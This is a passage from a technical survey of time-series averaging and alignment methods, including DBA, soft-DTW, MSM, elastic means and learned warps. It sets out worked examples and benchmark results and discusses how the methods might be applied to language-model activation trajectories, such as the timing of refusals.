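z(u) ← z(u) − η · Σ ( z(u) − x(v) )

where the sum covers the tokens of the chosen response that DTW matches to u, and η is a small step size. In the example above, the template is (1, 2, 3, 4) and the response is (1, 2, 4, 5). With η = 0.05 and the diagonal path, the new template is (1, 2, 3.05, 4.05).

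A subgradient extends the idea of a slope to functions with sharp corners, which F has wherever two bowls meet. DBA is a subgradient method that uses the slope for the whole group and chooses a separate step size at each position to move the template straight to the mean.

A single update can raise F, because a step towards one response may move the template away from the others, so the method lacks DBA's guarantee that F never rises. The analyst can keep the best template found so far, but each calculation of F takes N extra alignments, so it makes sense to check only occasionally.

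The advantage is speed. After aligning 500 responses once, DBA has updated the template once and the stochastic method has updated it 500 times. Schultz and Jain compared the methods on 24 datasets, with the same 30 random starts for both:

| Passes through the data | Runs in which the stochastic method had the lower F | Average advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pass each | 98.3% | 29.1% |
| As many as DBA used, up to 50 | 61.8% | 0.1% |
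| 50 for the stochastic method, up to 50 for DBA | 86.5% | 2.7% |

The stochastic method is much better than DBA after a single pass. With equal computation, the two perform about equally by the time DBA stops, and further passes give the stochastic method only a small advantage. It did worse than DBA on some data. On the dataset where DBA's results varied most between starts, the stochastic method had an average F of 28.4 after 50 passes, compared with 22.7 for DBA.

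On the four largest datasets, the stochastic method needed five to ten times fewer alignments to match DBA's final result, excluding the roughly 5.5% of runs in which it never matched it. Schultz and Jain recommend the stochastic method for groups of more than about 50 series, because DBA tends to find better solutions sooner in small groups. DBA therefore suits 20 or 30 responses to one prompt, while the stochastic method is worth considering for several hundred.

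However, Schultz and Jain counted alignments rather than elapsed time, and DBA is easier to run in parallel. Its alignments within a round don't depend on one another, so a computer with enough processors can do them all at once, while the stochastic method has to finish each update before starting the next alignment. On such a machine, DBA could finish first even if it needs ten times as many alignments.

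The stochastic method also requires a step size, η. Schultz and Jain lowered it steadily from 0.05 to 0.005 during the first pass and then kept it constant. They warn that finding the best schedule for a particular dataset can take much longer than running DBA. An analyst can also use the stochastic method to find a good starting template and then refine it with DBA. The final template is then an average along its own optimal warping paths, which the stochastic method alone does not guarantee.

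## Smoothed, constrained and alternative forms of averaging

DBA can return a template that looks like none of the responses, even when its F is low. For example, two responses might have the same broad hump at different heights, L = (0, 1, 2, 1, 0) and H = (0, 3, 4, 3, 0). If DBA starts from L, DTW matches all three high values of H to L's peak, because 2 is the template's closest value to each of them. It matches L's two shoulders to the zeros of H. The update turns the hump into a spike, and further rounds leave the spike unchanged.

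| Template | Source | F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0.5, 3, 0.5, 0) | DBA starting from L | 3 |
| (0.33, 2.5, 3, 2.5, 0.33) | DBA starting from H | 4.33 |
| (0, 2, 3, 2, 0) | Averaging by position | 6 |

The spike has the lowest F of the three, so an analyst who tries several starts and keeps the template with the lowest F will pick the worst shape. Starting from H instead flattens the top of the hump, because DTW spreads L's single peak over three template positions.

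In *Time-series Averaging Using Constrained Dynamic Time Warping with Tolerance*, Morel, Achard and colleagues (2018) show the same collapse in two real sets of 319 and 101 series. After four rounds of DBA, the high values had shrunk to a single point. They point out that rescaling every series to the same range, the obvious remedy, may fail because noise can distort the extremes and one rescaling may not fit every peak in a series.

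DBA also reacts abruptly to small changes. In the update we worked by hand in the previous section, moving one template value from 3.01 to 2.99 changed the alignment path and produced a different final template.

### Soft-DTW and the parameter γ

Cuturi and Blondel (2017), in *Soft-DTW*, deal with the abrupt switch by letting every path contribute. They replace the minimum over path costs a₁, …, aₙ with a soft minimum:

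softmin(a₁, …, aₙ) = −γ log Σₖ exp(−aₖ/γ)

Each path gets a weight proportional to exp(−aₖ/γ), so cheap paths count most. The positive parameter γ sets how quickly the weight falls as the cost rises. For two paths with costs 1 and 2:

| γ | Soft minimum | Weight of the cheaper path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 99.995% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 73% |
| 10 | −5.44 | 52% |

Nobody has to list the paths. Using the soft minimum in place of the minimum in each cell of the DTW table gives the right total, and a second pass, backwards through the table, gives E(u, v), the total weight of all paths that match template position u to token v. The slope of the soft-DTW cost at position u is then

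Σᵥ 2 E(u, v) · (z(u) − x(v))

With ordinary DTW, E(u, v) is 1 on the best path and 0 elsewhere. With soft-DTW, it is a weighted average over all paths and changes smoothly with the template. An optimiser adjusts the template using the gradient of the soft-DTW loss, summed over the responses. Cuturi and Blondel divide each loss by the response's length so that long responses don't dominate the sum.

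In the hand-worked update, three paths tied. Two matched the template's third value to 4. The other matched it to 2 and left DBA at a worse template. For small γ, soft-DTW gives each tied path a third of the weight, so the slope pushes the third value up, towards the better template.

Near the tie, the costs of the diagonal path and the bad path differ by 4(z(3) − 3), which is 0.04 when z(3) = 3.01. With γ = 1, the bad path still has 96% of the diagonal path's weight. With γ = 0.01 it has 2%, and with γ = 0.001 it has practically none, so the switch is almost as abrupt as in ordinary DTW.

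A large γ blurs the template. As γ grows, all paths approach equal weight, regardless of which values they match. For the single response (0, 1, 0) and a template of three positions, the best template approaches (0.26, 0.47, 0.26). The jump loses more than half its height, even though there is only one response to average.

### Small γ or a smooth template

Cuturi and Blondel compared soft-DTW with DBA on 79 datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of labelled time series. For each dataset, they averaged ten series from one class and repeated this ten times. The table gives the share of datasets on which the soft-DTW template had the lower loss under ordinary DTW.

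| γ | Random start | Start from the mean by position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 47% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.001 | 97% | 90% |

A small amount of smoothing therefore helps find a template with a lower DTW cost. These figures measure how often soft-DTW did better, not by how much. The mean by position also requires all series to have the same length, and responses vary in length.

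The plotted averages, however, look better with a large γ. On a set of heartbeats, both DBA and soft-DTW with γ = 0.01 produced a small kink that no heartbeat contained, while γ = 1 gave a smooth curve close to the data. Cuturi and Blondel attribute the kink to a bad local optimum. But Brill and colleagues found that even the exact barycenter of two heartbeats can have such a kink, and the spike in the example above also has a lower F than the natural-looking average. A large γ probably removes these artefacts by changing the objective, which is why its templates look better but score worse. The DTW cost is therefore a poor basis for choosing γ when the template should resemble the responses.

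### The soft-DTW divergence

Soft-DTW has a bias that ordinary DTW lacks. Its soft minimum includes paths with larger total distances than the best one, so a template can achieve a lower loss by reducing those distances, for example by moving its values closer together.

For the response x = (0, 1) and γ = 1, if the template is also (0, 1), the three possible paths have total squared differences of 0, 1 and 1, and soft-DTW is −0.55. If the template is (0.2, 0.8), the diagonal path's total rises to 0.08 but the other two fall to 0.72, and soft-DTW drops to −0.64, so the flatter template is "closer" to x than x itself. Blondel, Mensch and Vert (2020) proved in *Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series* that, with squared differences, soft-DTW is never smallest when the two sequences are equal.

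Their correction subtracts half of each sequence's soft-DTW cost with itself:

D(z, x) = S(z, x) − ½ S(z, z) − ½ S(x, x)

where S is the soft-DTW cost. In the example, the template (0, 1) now scores exactly 0. The template (0.2, 0.8) scores −0.64 + 0.44 + 0.28, or about 0.07, so flattening no longer pays. When computing a barycenter, the last term is constant, and S(z, z) is the same for every response. The correction therefore adds only one alignment per step, of the template with itself.

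Blondel and colleagues proved that D is never negative, and is 0 only for equal sequences, for two local costs other than squared differences. For squared differences, the case that matters most here, they proved only that the slope is zero when the sequences are equal, and conjectured the rest from numerical checks. Later work sometimes cites the result as if they had proved it for squared differences too.

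They computed one average per class in each of 84 UCR datasets and assigned each test series to the class with the nearest average. They compared classification accuracy because any direct score of the templates would favour the method that optimises it. The divergence reached at least 99% of soft-DTW's accuracy on 82% of the datasets, while soft-DTW reached 99% of the divergence's accuracy on 56%. Giving every alignment path equal weight was less accurate than ordinary DTW on most datasets.

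### Limiting how far one position can stretch

Morel and colleagues attack the collapse directly. In ordinary DTW, a path can stay at one template position for any number of tokens. Their constrained version requires every step to advance both sequences, one of them by a single element and the other by up to K elements. No position can then match more than K elements. For K = 2, the recursion is

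D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j−1) + c(i, j), D(i−1, j−2) + c(i, j−1) + c(i, j), D(i−2, j−1) + c(i−1, j) + c(i, j) }

The second and third options cover two elements in one step and pay for both. The rest of DBA stays the same.

One update with K = 2 gives (0, 2, 3, 0.5, 0) for the template L and the response H. The constraint preserves the left shoulder of the hump but not the right one, so it reduces the collapse but does not rule it out.

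Morel and colleagues tested the method on 20 UCR datasets, again assigning each series to the class with the nearest average:

| Method | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| DBA | 71.1% |
| Constrained, K = 2 | 72.7% |
| Constrained, K = 7 (best fixed value) | 74.3% |
| Constrained, best K for each dataset | 76.4% |

The last row overstates performance, because K was chosen for each dataset using its test results. The fixed values of K from 2 to 11 all beat DBA on average, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. But about half of the advantage at K = 7 comes from one dataset, Wafer, where accuracy rose from 41% to 73%.

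On TwoPatterns, a simulated dataset in which the same event can come much earlier in one series than in another, the constraint lowered accuracy from 98% to 77% with K = 2 and to 95% with K = 11. Accuracy fell because the step rule limits how far apart matched events can be. With K = 2, an event at template position 10 can match only tokens 6 to 19 of a response, since the path starts at the first token of both sequences.

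The rule also limits how much the template and a response can differ in length. A template of m positions can align with a longer response of n tokens only if n − 1 ≤ K(m − 1), so a 100-position template needs K = 5 to reach the end of a 400-token response. The test didn't cover this limit, because all series within a dataset had the same length.

Morel and colleagues also record the standard deviation of the values matched to each template position, which they call the tolerance. Using it in the classifier raised the average accuracy to 81.1%, again with K chosen on the test results. For a group of responses, the tolerance shows where the signals agree and where they vary widely around the average. Morel and colleagues argue that the tolerance means little with DBA, whose collapsed paths concentrate the variation in a few positions.

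### Charging for each stretch with move-split-merge

DTW does not penalize stretching itself. The move-split-merge (MSM) distance treats alignment as editing. A move changes one value into another, with a penalty equal to their absolute difference. A split duplicates a value and a merge joins two values into one, each with a penalty of at least a fixed constant c.

The extra charge depends on the neighbours. Suppose the path stays at value z in one sequence while the other advances from y to x. If x lies between y and z, the step costs c. Otherwise it costs

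c + min(|x − y|, |x − z|)

The traces a = (0, 1, 0) and b = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) from the first section have a DTW distance of 0 but an MSM distance of 2c, which is c for each extra token of preamble in b. Unlike DTW, MSM is a metric, so the medoid bounds and exact search shortcuts described earlier apply to it.

The charge can prevent the collapse of the hump. Aligning L and H along the diagonal gives a total of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. The DTW path would have 4 in value differences plus four charges, for a total of 8 if c = 1. MSM then uses the diagonal, and averaging the matched values gives (0, 2, 3, 2, 0), which has the right shape. If c is below 0.5, the collapsed path again has the lower total.

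*Barycentre Averaging for the Move-Split-Merge Time Series Distance* runs the DBA loop with MSM paths. It still replaces each template value with the mean of its matches, although MSM adds up absolute differences. DBA's proof that F can't increase depends on squared differences, so it doesn't apply here.

The paper tested the templates as cluster centres in k-means on 111 UCR datasets. Clustering accuracy is the share of series placed in the right cluster under the best matching of clusters to true classes. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the clusters and the true classes agree on which pairs of series belong together, corrected for chance.

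| Distance | Centre | Accuracy | Adjusted Rand index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSM | MSM average | 56.0% | 23.9% |
| MSM | Mean by position | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| DTW | DBA | 54.0% | 20.6% |
| Euclidean | Mean by position | 51.6% | 18.6% |
| DTW | Mean by position | 49.0% | 16.2% |

The MSM average did significantly better than the other four, but it was only two points more accurate than DBA. Combining DTW distances with an unaligned mean was worse than not aligning at all. The MSM average also beat the MSM medoid on the adjusted Rand index, which is some evidence for computing a template rather than picking a member of the group. Clustering took a mean of over an hour per dataset with MSM or DBA averages, compared with a few minutes when the centre was a mean by position.

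In recordings of people drawing a gun, small peaks before and after the main movement mark when the actor takes the gun out and puts it back. The MSM average kept these peaks, while DBA and the mean by position lost them. Keeping such details is close to what an analyst would want from a template.

### Soft-MSM

Holder and Bagnall (2026), in *Soft-MSM*, combine the MSM charges with a soft minimum. Besides smoothing the choice of path, they have to smooth the charge itself, because its slope changes abruptly when x moves outside the interval between y and z. They replace absolute with squared differences and set the charge to

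c + (1 − g) · softmin{ (x − y)², (x − z)² }

where g is close to 1 when x lies between y and z and close to 0 when it doesn't.

They averaged ten series from one class at a time, as Cuturi and Blondel had, but on 112 UCR datasets. They compared Soft-MSM with the 2023 MSM average by MSM cost, and soft-DTW with DBA by DTW cost. The table shows how often the soft version had the lower cost.

| γ | Soft-MSM against MSM average | Soft-DTW against DBA |
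| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.3% | 2.8% |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 48.6% |
| 0.01 | 97.2% | 86.2% |
| 0.001 | 97.2% | 93.6% |

Soft-MSM works over a wider range of γ, which helps an analyst who can't tune it carefully. However, its larger advantage may come partly from a weaker baseline, whose mean update isn't matched to the MSM cost. Because the two columns use different costs, they don't show which template is better.

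Soft-MSM centres gave clustering accuracy over two points higher than soft-DTW centres did, and class averages from Soft-MSM classified test series significantly better. Holder and Bagnall used a significance threshold of 0.1, which is more lenient than the usual 0.05.

A large γ can also cancel the penalty for stretching. In a flat section, where x, y and z are equal, the formula gives c − 0.35γ, which is negative when c = 0.3 and γ = 1. Stretching a flat section would then lower the alignment cost. Like soft-DTW, Soft-MSM isn't 0 for identical sequences. Holder and Bagnall define the same kind of divergence to correct this but leave open whether it can be negative.

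### Weighting matches by uncertainty

All of these methods trust every token equally. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-DTW for Sequences and Visual Tokens*, give each possible match a variance σ² and use the local cost

‖x − y‖² / σ² + d log σ²

for vectors with d components. A high variance shrinks the first term, so an unreliable match counts less, but it raises the second term, so the method can't escape all mismatches by calling them uncertain. For single numbers that differ by 2, the cost is 4 with σ² = 1, 2.39 with σ² = 4 and 3.02 with σ² = 16.

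A small neural network predicts the variances, so the method needs training data. Wang and colleagues developed it for time series, body movements and images. If applied to activations, it could reduce the influence of tokens with erratic values. It could also learn to give less weight to an event that only some responses contain, because that event often has no match in the other responses.

### The methods on activation trajectories

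| Method | Objective | Tuning parameter | Computing cost | Typical artefact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DBA | Squared DTW distances | None | One table per response and round | Spikes, flat stretches |
| Soft-DTW | Soft-DTW costs | γ | Two passes, whole table in memory | Flattened events if γ is large |
| Soft-DTW divergence | Soft-DTW costs minus self-costs | γ | One extra alignment per step | Poor local optima |
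| Constrained DBA | DTW costs over limited steps | K | Rises with K | Misaligned events after long delays |
| MSM average | MSM distances | c | Similar to DBA | Spikes if c is small, blurred events if it is large |
| Soft-MSM | Smoothed MSM costs | c and γ | More per cell than soft-DTW | Blurred events if γ is large |
| Uncertainty-weighted DTW | Weighted soft costs plus a variance penalty | γ and the penalty's weight | Requires a trained network | Discounted events |

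Several of these methods are easy to try on the same group of series with Tavenard and Divo's code example for tslearn, a Python toolkit. The example plots the averages produced by a position-by-position mean, DBA, the stochastic method and soft-DTW.

The benchmark results come mostly from series of equal length with one value per step. The longest series in the constrained-DBA test had 637 steps. Classification and clustering accuracy don't measure whether an event is at the right place on the template, which is often the reason for aligning responses.

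The right γ depends on the scale of the signal, because γ is compared with squared differences. If the signal is ten times larger, γ must be a hundred times larger to have the same effect. For standardised activation vectors with 4,096 independent, normally distributed components, the squared distance between two unrelated vectors has a standard deviation of about 181. The total squared distances along different paths would differ by hundreds through noise alone, and γ = 1 would put almost all the weight on one path.

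A single projection can have the opposite problem. If a refusal signal varies only between 0 and 0.1, no pair of tokens can add more than 0.01 to the cost. A path between two 300-token sequences has at most 599 pairs, so its total cost is less than 6. With γ = 1, the best path then has at most 400 times the weight of the worst. Since there are about 10²²⁷ possible paths, the template would average over a vast number of poor alignments.

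The benchmark studies could use class labels to choose γ or K, but responses to a single prompt usually have no such labels. An analyst could instead mark an event visible in the text, such as the first sentence of a refusal, and choose the value that best aligns this event across responses not used to build the template.

MSM is also harder to apply to full activation vectors, because it depends on whether one value lies between two others, and "between" has no single meaning for vectors. Holder and Bagnall's software accepts series with several values per step, but they tested only single-number series. For now, the evidence for MSM supports using it on one projection at a time. Long responses may also need a larger c, because MSM applies the penalty for a split only once, while the resulting shift can last for hundreds of tokens, long enough for chance matches in the noise to outweigh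 the penalty.

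## Repeated re-alignment to a group mean

A DTW path can change pace at every token, so it can fit noise as easily as a shared event. Another family of methods limits this freedom by giving each response an explicit time warp φᵢ, usually a simple function with a few adjustable numbers. The analyst then repeats a short loop:

1. Start with a template z, for example the mean of the responses by relative progress.
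2. For each response, find the time warp that brings it closest to z.
3. Use the warps to move all the responses onto the template's clock, and average them to get a new z.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the template stops changing.

DBA also alternates alignment and averaging, but it stores each alignment as a list of matched pairs. For a 500-token response and a 100-position template, the list has at least 500 pairs. An explicit warp can be as simple as this:

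| Warp | Form | Numbers to fit per response | Difference it can correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shift | φ(t) = t + b | 1 | A longer preamble |
| Linear | φ(t) = at + b | 2 | A longer preamble and a slower pace throughout |
| Piecewise linear, one knot | Two straight lines that meet | 4 | One change of pace within the response |

The analyst can also invert, plot and average these functions, and so can choose the template's timing instead of keeping that of the starting sequence. The evidence for these methods comes from brain recordings, health data, standard time-series datasets and simulations, not from language-model activations.

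### Woody's shifts for brain responses

The brain's electrical response to a sound or a flash is weak compared with its background activity, so researchers average many repetitions. The delay varies from one repetition to the next, which flattens the average. *Characterization of an adaptive filter* (Woody, 1967) introduced a method that corrects for this by shifting each recording. *Use of an adaptive filter to characterize signal-noise relationships* (Harris and Woody, 1969) describes how the method cross-correlates each recording with a reference, which means sliding one along the other, multiplying the overlapping values and adding up the products. The method shifts each recording to the position with the highest sum, then averages the shifted recordings to make the next reference.

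For example, take three signals with the same short pattern at different positions:

- x₁ = (0, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0)
- x₂ = (0, 0, 2, 1, 0, 0)
- x₃ = (0, 0, 0, 2, 1, 0)

Their mean is (0, 0.67, 1, 1, 0.33, 0). Placing the pattern at position 3 of this mean gives a sum of 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, while positions 2 and 4 each give 2.33, so all three patterns end up at position 3. The new mean is (0, 0, 2, 1, 0, 0). Its peak is twice as high, and another round doesn't change it.

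Shifts suit responses that differ only in the length of their preamble. If the gap between two events also varies, a shift can line up only one of them.

### Why the fit doesn't determine the timing

If the analyst starts from x₁ instead of the mean, all the patterns move to position 2. The fit is just as good, but every event on the template comes one token earlier.

The same ambiguity affects every kind of warp. The model predicts the signal of response i at token t as z(φᵢ(t)). Now apply an extra warp h to the template and to all the responses, so that z′(u) = z(h⁻¹(u)) and φ′ᵢ = h ∘ φᵢ. The new prediction is

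z′(φ′ᵢ(t)) = z(h⁻¹(h(φᵢ(t)))) = z(φᵢ(t))

which is the same as the old one for every token of every response. The data therefore can't determine h, and the template inherits its timing from wherever the loop started.

The usual remedy is to centre the warps, which means requiring the average warp to be the identity. For a template moment u, φᵢ⁻¹(u) is the corresponding moment in response i. The average over the group is

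m(u) = (1/N) Σᵢ φᵢ⁻¹(u)

Setting the extra warp h to m moves each template moment to the average time at which the responses reach it. The new inverse warps are φᵢ⁻¹ ∘ m⁻¹, which average to m ∘ m⁻¹, the identity.

Suppose an event comes at 20% of one response and 60% of another, and the first response is the starting template. The event is then at 20% on the template, and m(20%) = (20% + 60%) / 2 = 40%. After centring, the warps are:

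| Response | Before the event | After the event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event at 20% | 0–20% maps to 0–40% | 20–100% maps to 40–100% |
| Event at 60% | 0–60% maps to 0–40% | 60–100% maps to 40–100% |

Starting from the second response gives the same result. But neither response has the event at 40%, so the analyst should also report how much the event times vary, which can be calculated from the warps.

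An analyst can centre a DBA template in a similar way, by averaging the token numbers that the paths match to each template position. For the traces a = (0, 1, 0) and b = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), the jump comes at token 2 in a and token 4 in b, so the centred template places it at their average, token 3.

*Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex* computes its reference timing directly from a group of trials, recorded while monkeys drew strokes. It marks eight events in every trial, such as the go cue and the start of the stroke, and finds the median duration of each segment between events. It then joins these medians into a "median trial" and rescales each segment of every trial to match. This method works for responses with clear landmarks in the text, but the medians may not add up to a typical length. For example, three responses with segments of (10, 10, 40), (10, 40,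 10) and (40, 10, 10) tokens each have 60 tokens in total, but their median response has only 30.

### Industrial batches and growth curves

Chemical engineers face the same problem when they repeat a production process and each batch takes a different amount of time. Kassidas, MacGregor and Taylor (1998), in *Synchronization of Batch Trajectories Using Dynamic Time Warping*, aligned the batches to a reference batch with DTW and averaged them. They then gave more weight to measurements that stayed close to the average, such as a temperature that followed the same course in every batch, and aligned the batches again. The same reweighting could help with activation vectors that have many noisy components. But a component that happened to line up well in the first round would also gain weight, even if it was uninformative.

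*Curve Registration* (Ramsay and Li, 1998) uses smooth warps instead of DTW paths. The slope of each warp is the exponential of another function, W(t). An exponential is always positive, so the warp never runs backwards. A penalty on how quickly W changes keeps the warp simple, and a very strong penalty makes it a straight line. Children's growth is a standard example of data that needs such warps, because most children have an adolescent growth spurt but at different ages.

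### The elastic mean

Flexible warps can reduce the plain squared difference without making the signals more alike. Suppose signal a is 1 during the middle 30% of the template's time axis and 0 elsewhere, and signal b is 0 throughout. Their average is 0.5 in the middle, so each signal has a mean squared error of 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. If the same extra warp squeezes the middle 30% of both signals into 1% of the axis, the error drops to 0.0025 because the signals differ over less of the axis.

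Srivastava and colleagues solved this problem in *Registration of Functional Data Using Fisher-Rao Metric* (2011) with a distance that doesn't change when both signals undergo the same warp. The method replaces each signal x with

q(t) = sign(x′(t)) · √|x′(t)|

where x′ is the slope, and measures the squared difference between the q functions. If a warp squeezes a section into a tenth of its time, its slopes become ten times steeper. The squared difference at each moment therefore also becomes ten times larger, but the section lasts only a tenth as long. For a single signal, the integral of q² is the total amount by which the signal rises and falls. A jump from 0 to 1 and back gives 2, however long it lasts.

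*Shape-Preserving Treatment Effects for Functional Outcomes* (Chabassier, Olivier and colleagues, 2026) describes how to compute the resulting template, called the phase-centred elastic mean, in three steps. The method first finds the shape with the smallest average squared distance to the group when each signal is given its best warp. It then centres the warps and finally averages the aligned signals. *Joint Registration and Conformal Prediction for Partially Observed Functional Data* (2025) finds each warp with dynamic programming, as DTW does. It keeps both the aligned signals and the warps, so an analyst can study differences in the signal separately from differences in timing.

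The elastic mean also averages the warps in an unusual way. It represents each one by the square root of its slope, which turns the warps into points on a sphere of radius 1. Their average is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances along the surface. In the example with events at 20% and 60%, this puts the event at

(√0.2 + √0.6)² / [ (√0.2 + √0.6)² + (√0.8 + √0.4)² ] = 0.39

or 39% instead of 40%. The difference is small, but it shows that "typical timing" depends on how the analyst averages the warps.

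Because q depends only on slopes, a constant difference in level between two responses doesn't affect the alignment. This avoids the problem that Brill and colleagues found with heartbeats, where such a difference enlarged a false kink in the DTW barycenter. But using slopes also makes the method sensitive to noise. In a 300-token signal, one jump of height 1 contributes 2 to the integral of q². If noise changes the signal by about 0.1 from each token to the next, the noise contributes about 30. An activation signal would therefore need smoothing before alignment.

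Chabassier and colleagues demonstrate the elastic mean on simulated patients who lose weight sharply on a drug and then regain it, each at a different time. The ordinary average effect is a long, shallow plateau with no sign of the rebound, but the difference between the elastic means of the treated and untreated groups shows both the drop and the rebound. On real weight records from people who started GLP-1 weight-loss drugs, their method also revealed a rebound that the ordinary average hid.

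They point out that the difference between two elastic means isn't the elastic mean of the individual differences. The same would apply when comparing refusing and complying responses. Subtracting one group's template from the other's compares two typical shapes, but doesn't show how any particular response would have changed.

### Piecewise-linear warps in neural recordings

Williams, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Precise Temporal Patterns in Large-Scale Neural Recordings*, tested how much flexibility such warps need. They fitted one template per neuron and one warp per trial, shared by all neurons. Sharing a warp makes it harder to fit the noise in any single neuron. The equivalent for activation vectors is one warp shared by all components.

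They first simulated 100 noisy copies of one curve with random delays. Shifts recovered the curve accurately. Linear warps did slightly worse because they fitted an unnecessary extra parameter per trial. DBA produced a noisy template and needlessly complicated warping paths. In a harder simulation, they generated the activity of five neurons from warps with one knot. A model with one knot explained 11.3% of the variance in held-out data, close to the 13.1% that the true model explained. Shifts and linear warps were too simple to recover the fine detail.

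They then applied the method to recordings from three kinds of animal:

| Recording | Size | Simplest warp that worked well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mice smelling an odour | 30 neurons, 45 trials | Shift |
| A monkey reaching for a target | 191 electrodes | Linear |
| Rats pressing a lever twice | 30 neurons, 1,265 trials | Shift |

In the mouse data, neurons' responses are timed to inhalation rather than to the odour's arrival. Williams and colleagues gave the model no information about breathing, but its shifts closely matched the start of each sniff. To check the alignment, they left out one neuron at a time, fitted the warps to the others and applied them to the neuron they had left out. The trial average then explained 107% more of the variance, on average, than it did before alignment, and 11% more than when trials were aligned to the measured sniffs. Linear warps were no better than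 shifts.

The monkey data had two events, the target's appearance and the movement, with a variable gap between them. Shifts aligned the activity around the movement but scattered the activity that followed the target's appearance. Linear warps aligned both, and adding a knot helped little more. A group of responses could have the same structure if each one restates the request at the start and refuses after a variable amount of reasoning.

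In the rat data, aligning the trials to the first lever press, the second or both did not reveal the rhythm of 6 to 7 cycles per second that appeared after the shifts. Williams and colleagues saw the rhythm in neurons they had left out of the fit, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of the fitting.

They conclude that DBA works well when the data have little noise and complex differences in timing, whereas neural recordings usually have a lot of noise and simple timing differences. It isn't clear which description fits language-model activations. Token-level signals are noisy, as Jaca and colleagues found, but a response that abandons one approach and starts another may differ from its neighbours in ways that two or three straight lines can't capture. All trials in these recordings also had the same length, so responses would first have to be placed on a relative-progress axis.

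### Penalties on the warp and the template

A more flexible warp always fits the data at least as well, even when the extra flexibility only follows noise. Williams and colleagues therefore add two penalties to the squared error. The warp penalty is

μ ∫ |φ(t) − t| dt

with time running from 0 to 1. The integral is the area between the warp and the identity line, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. At μ = 0, the warps can take any form that the chosen number of knots allows, and as μ grows they approach no warping at all.

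Without such a penalty, a response can appear to match an event it doesn't contain. Suppose the template has a plateau of height 1 in its middle 30%, and a response stays at 0. With no warping, the mean squared error is 0.3. A warp with two knots can pass through the plateau in almost no time, which removes nearly all the error. The area between this warp and the identity line is 0.075, so skipping the plateau lowers the total whenever μ is below 4. A response that never refuses could then appear to fit a refusal template almost perfectly.

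The warp penalty discourages large warps but doesn't centre them. In the example with events at 20% and 60%, suppose each warp has a single knot at the event. If the template has the event at position e, the two areas add up to

½|e − 0.2| + ½|e − 0.6|

This is 0.2 for every e between 0.2 and 0.6, so the penalty does not determine the timing within that range. For a larger group, the penalty is smallest at the median event time. Williams and colleagues start every warp at the identity but have no separate centring step, so an analyst who wants to interpret the template's timing should add one.

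The other penalty discourages rough templates. It adds up the squares of z(u − 1) − 2z(u) + z(u + 1), which is 0 along a straight line and large at a sharp turn. A one-position spike of height 1 gives 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, while the wider hump (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0) gives 1.5. The penalty smooths out noise, but it can also blur a signal that really jumps for a single token.

For each type of warp, Williams and colleagues tried 100 random combinations of penalties and kept the one that best predicted data left out of the fit. Separate tuning matters because a piecewise-linear warp often needs stronger penalties than a shift, so using the same penalties for both could lead to choosing the wrong type.

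### Learned warps for new responses

All the methods so far fit a separate warp to each response. *Diffeomorphic Temporal Alignment Nets for Time-series Joint Alignment and Averaging* instead trains a neural network, called DTAN, that takes a signal as input and outputs the numbers that define its warp. The warps are diffeomorphisms, which means they are smooth and have a smooth inverse. Once trained, the network can align a new signal in a single pass without further fitting.

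During training, the network learns to reduce the variance of the aligned signals around their mean. It can do this by compressing the parts where the signals differ, as in the example with the squeezed plateau. The paper shows that this can reduce the variance to zero while making the signals unrecognisable.

One way to prevent this is to penalise warps that are large or uneven. The other is to measure the error on each response's original timescale, which the paper calls the inverse consistency averaging error. The network aligns the signals and averages them, then uses the inverse warps to map the average back onto each original signal. In the squeezed example, the inverse warp expands the 1% where the signals differ to its original 30%, so the error returns to 0.075 and the distortion no longer reduces it.

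This second loss still doesn't determine the timing, because an extra warp shared by the whole group cancels out when the average is mapped back to each signal's time axis. The network starts with warps close to the identity, which should keep the timing reasonable, but interpreting the timing would still require centring.

The paper compares the methods by nearest-average classification on 84 UCR datasets:

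| Method | Settings tried per dataset | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean without alignment | 1 | 61.1% |
| DBA | 1 | 65.7% |
| Learned warps with a penalty | 96 | 74.9% |
| Learned warps with a penalty | 1 | 60.4% |
| Learned warps with the inverse consistency loss | 1 | 66.5% |

The 74.9% is too optimistic because the researchers who reported it used each dataset's test results to choose the best of the 96 settings. With the single setting that was most often best, the penalised version did no better than averaging without alignment, so the right penalty depends on the data. The inverse consistency loss avoids this tuning but was only slightly more accurate than DBA. Adding a term that pushes the averages of different classes apart raised its accuracy to 70.7%, but the term helps classification and has no obvious benefit for a template of one group.

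The main advantage of a learned warp is speed on new data. On a dataset with series of 426 steps, DBA took 4.2 seconds to average 30 new series, and the trained network took 0.02 seconds. But training took 566 seconds, so the network would need to average about 135 such groups before it saved any time. If the analyst already has a DBA template and only needs to align 30 new series to it, DTW takes 0.09 seconds. A learned warp therefore makes most sense for someone who expects a steady supply of similar responses, for example from monitoring a model in use. One group of 32 responses gives the network very little to learn from.

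The inverse consistency loss also works for series of different lengths. The network pads the shorter series but ignores the padding, and each point of the average uses only the series that reach it. As with averaging by token number, some parts of the template may therefore represent only a few responses.

### Convergence and stopping rules

Devilliers, Pennec and Allassonnière (2018), in *Inconsistency of Template Estimation with the Fréchet mean in Quotient Space*, proved that the loop always stops if the number of possible warps is finite and the warps preserve the size of a signal. As in the proof for DBA, neither step can raise the error. The analyst can therefore stop as soon as two successive templates are identical. In a simulation with 100,000 noisy, shifted copies of a 64-point signal, the loop stopped after 94 rounds.

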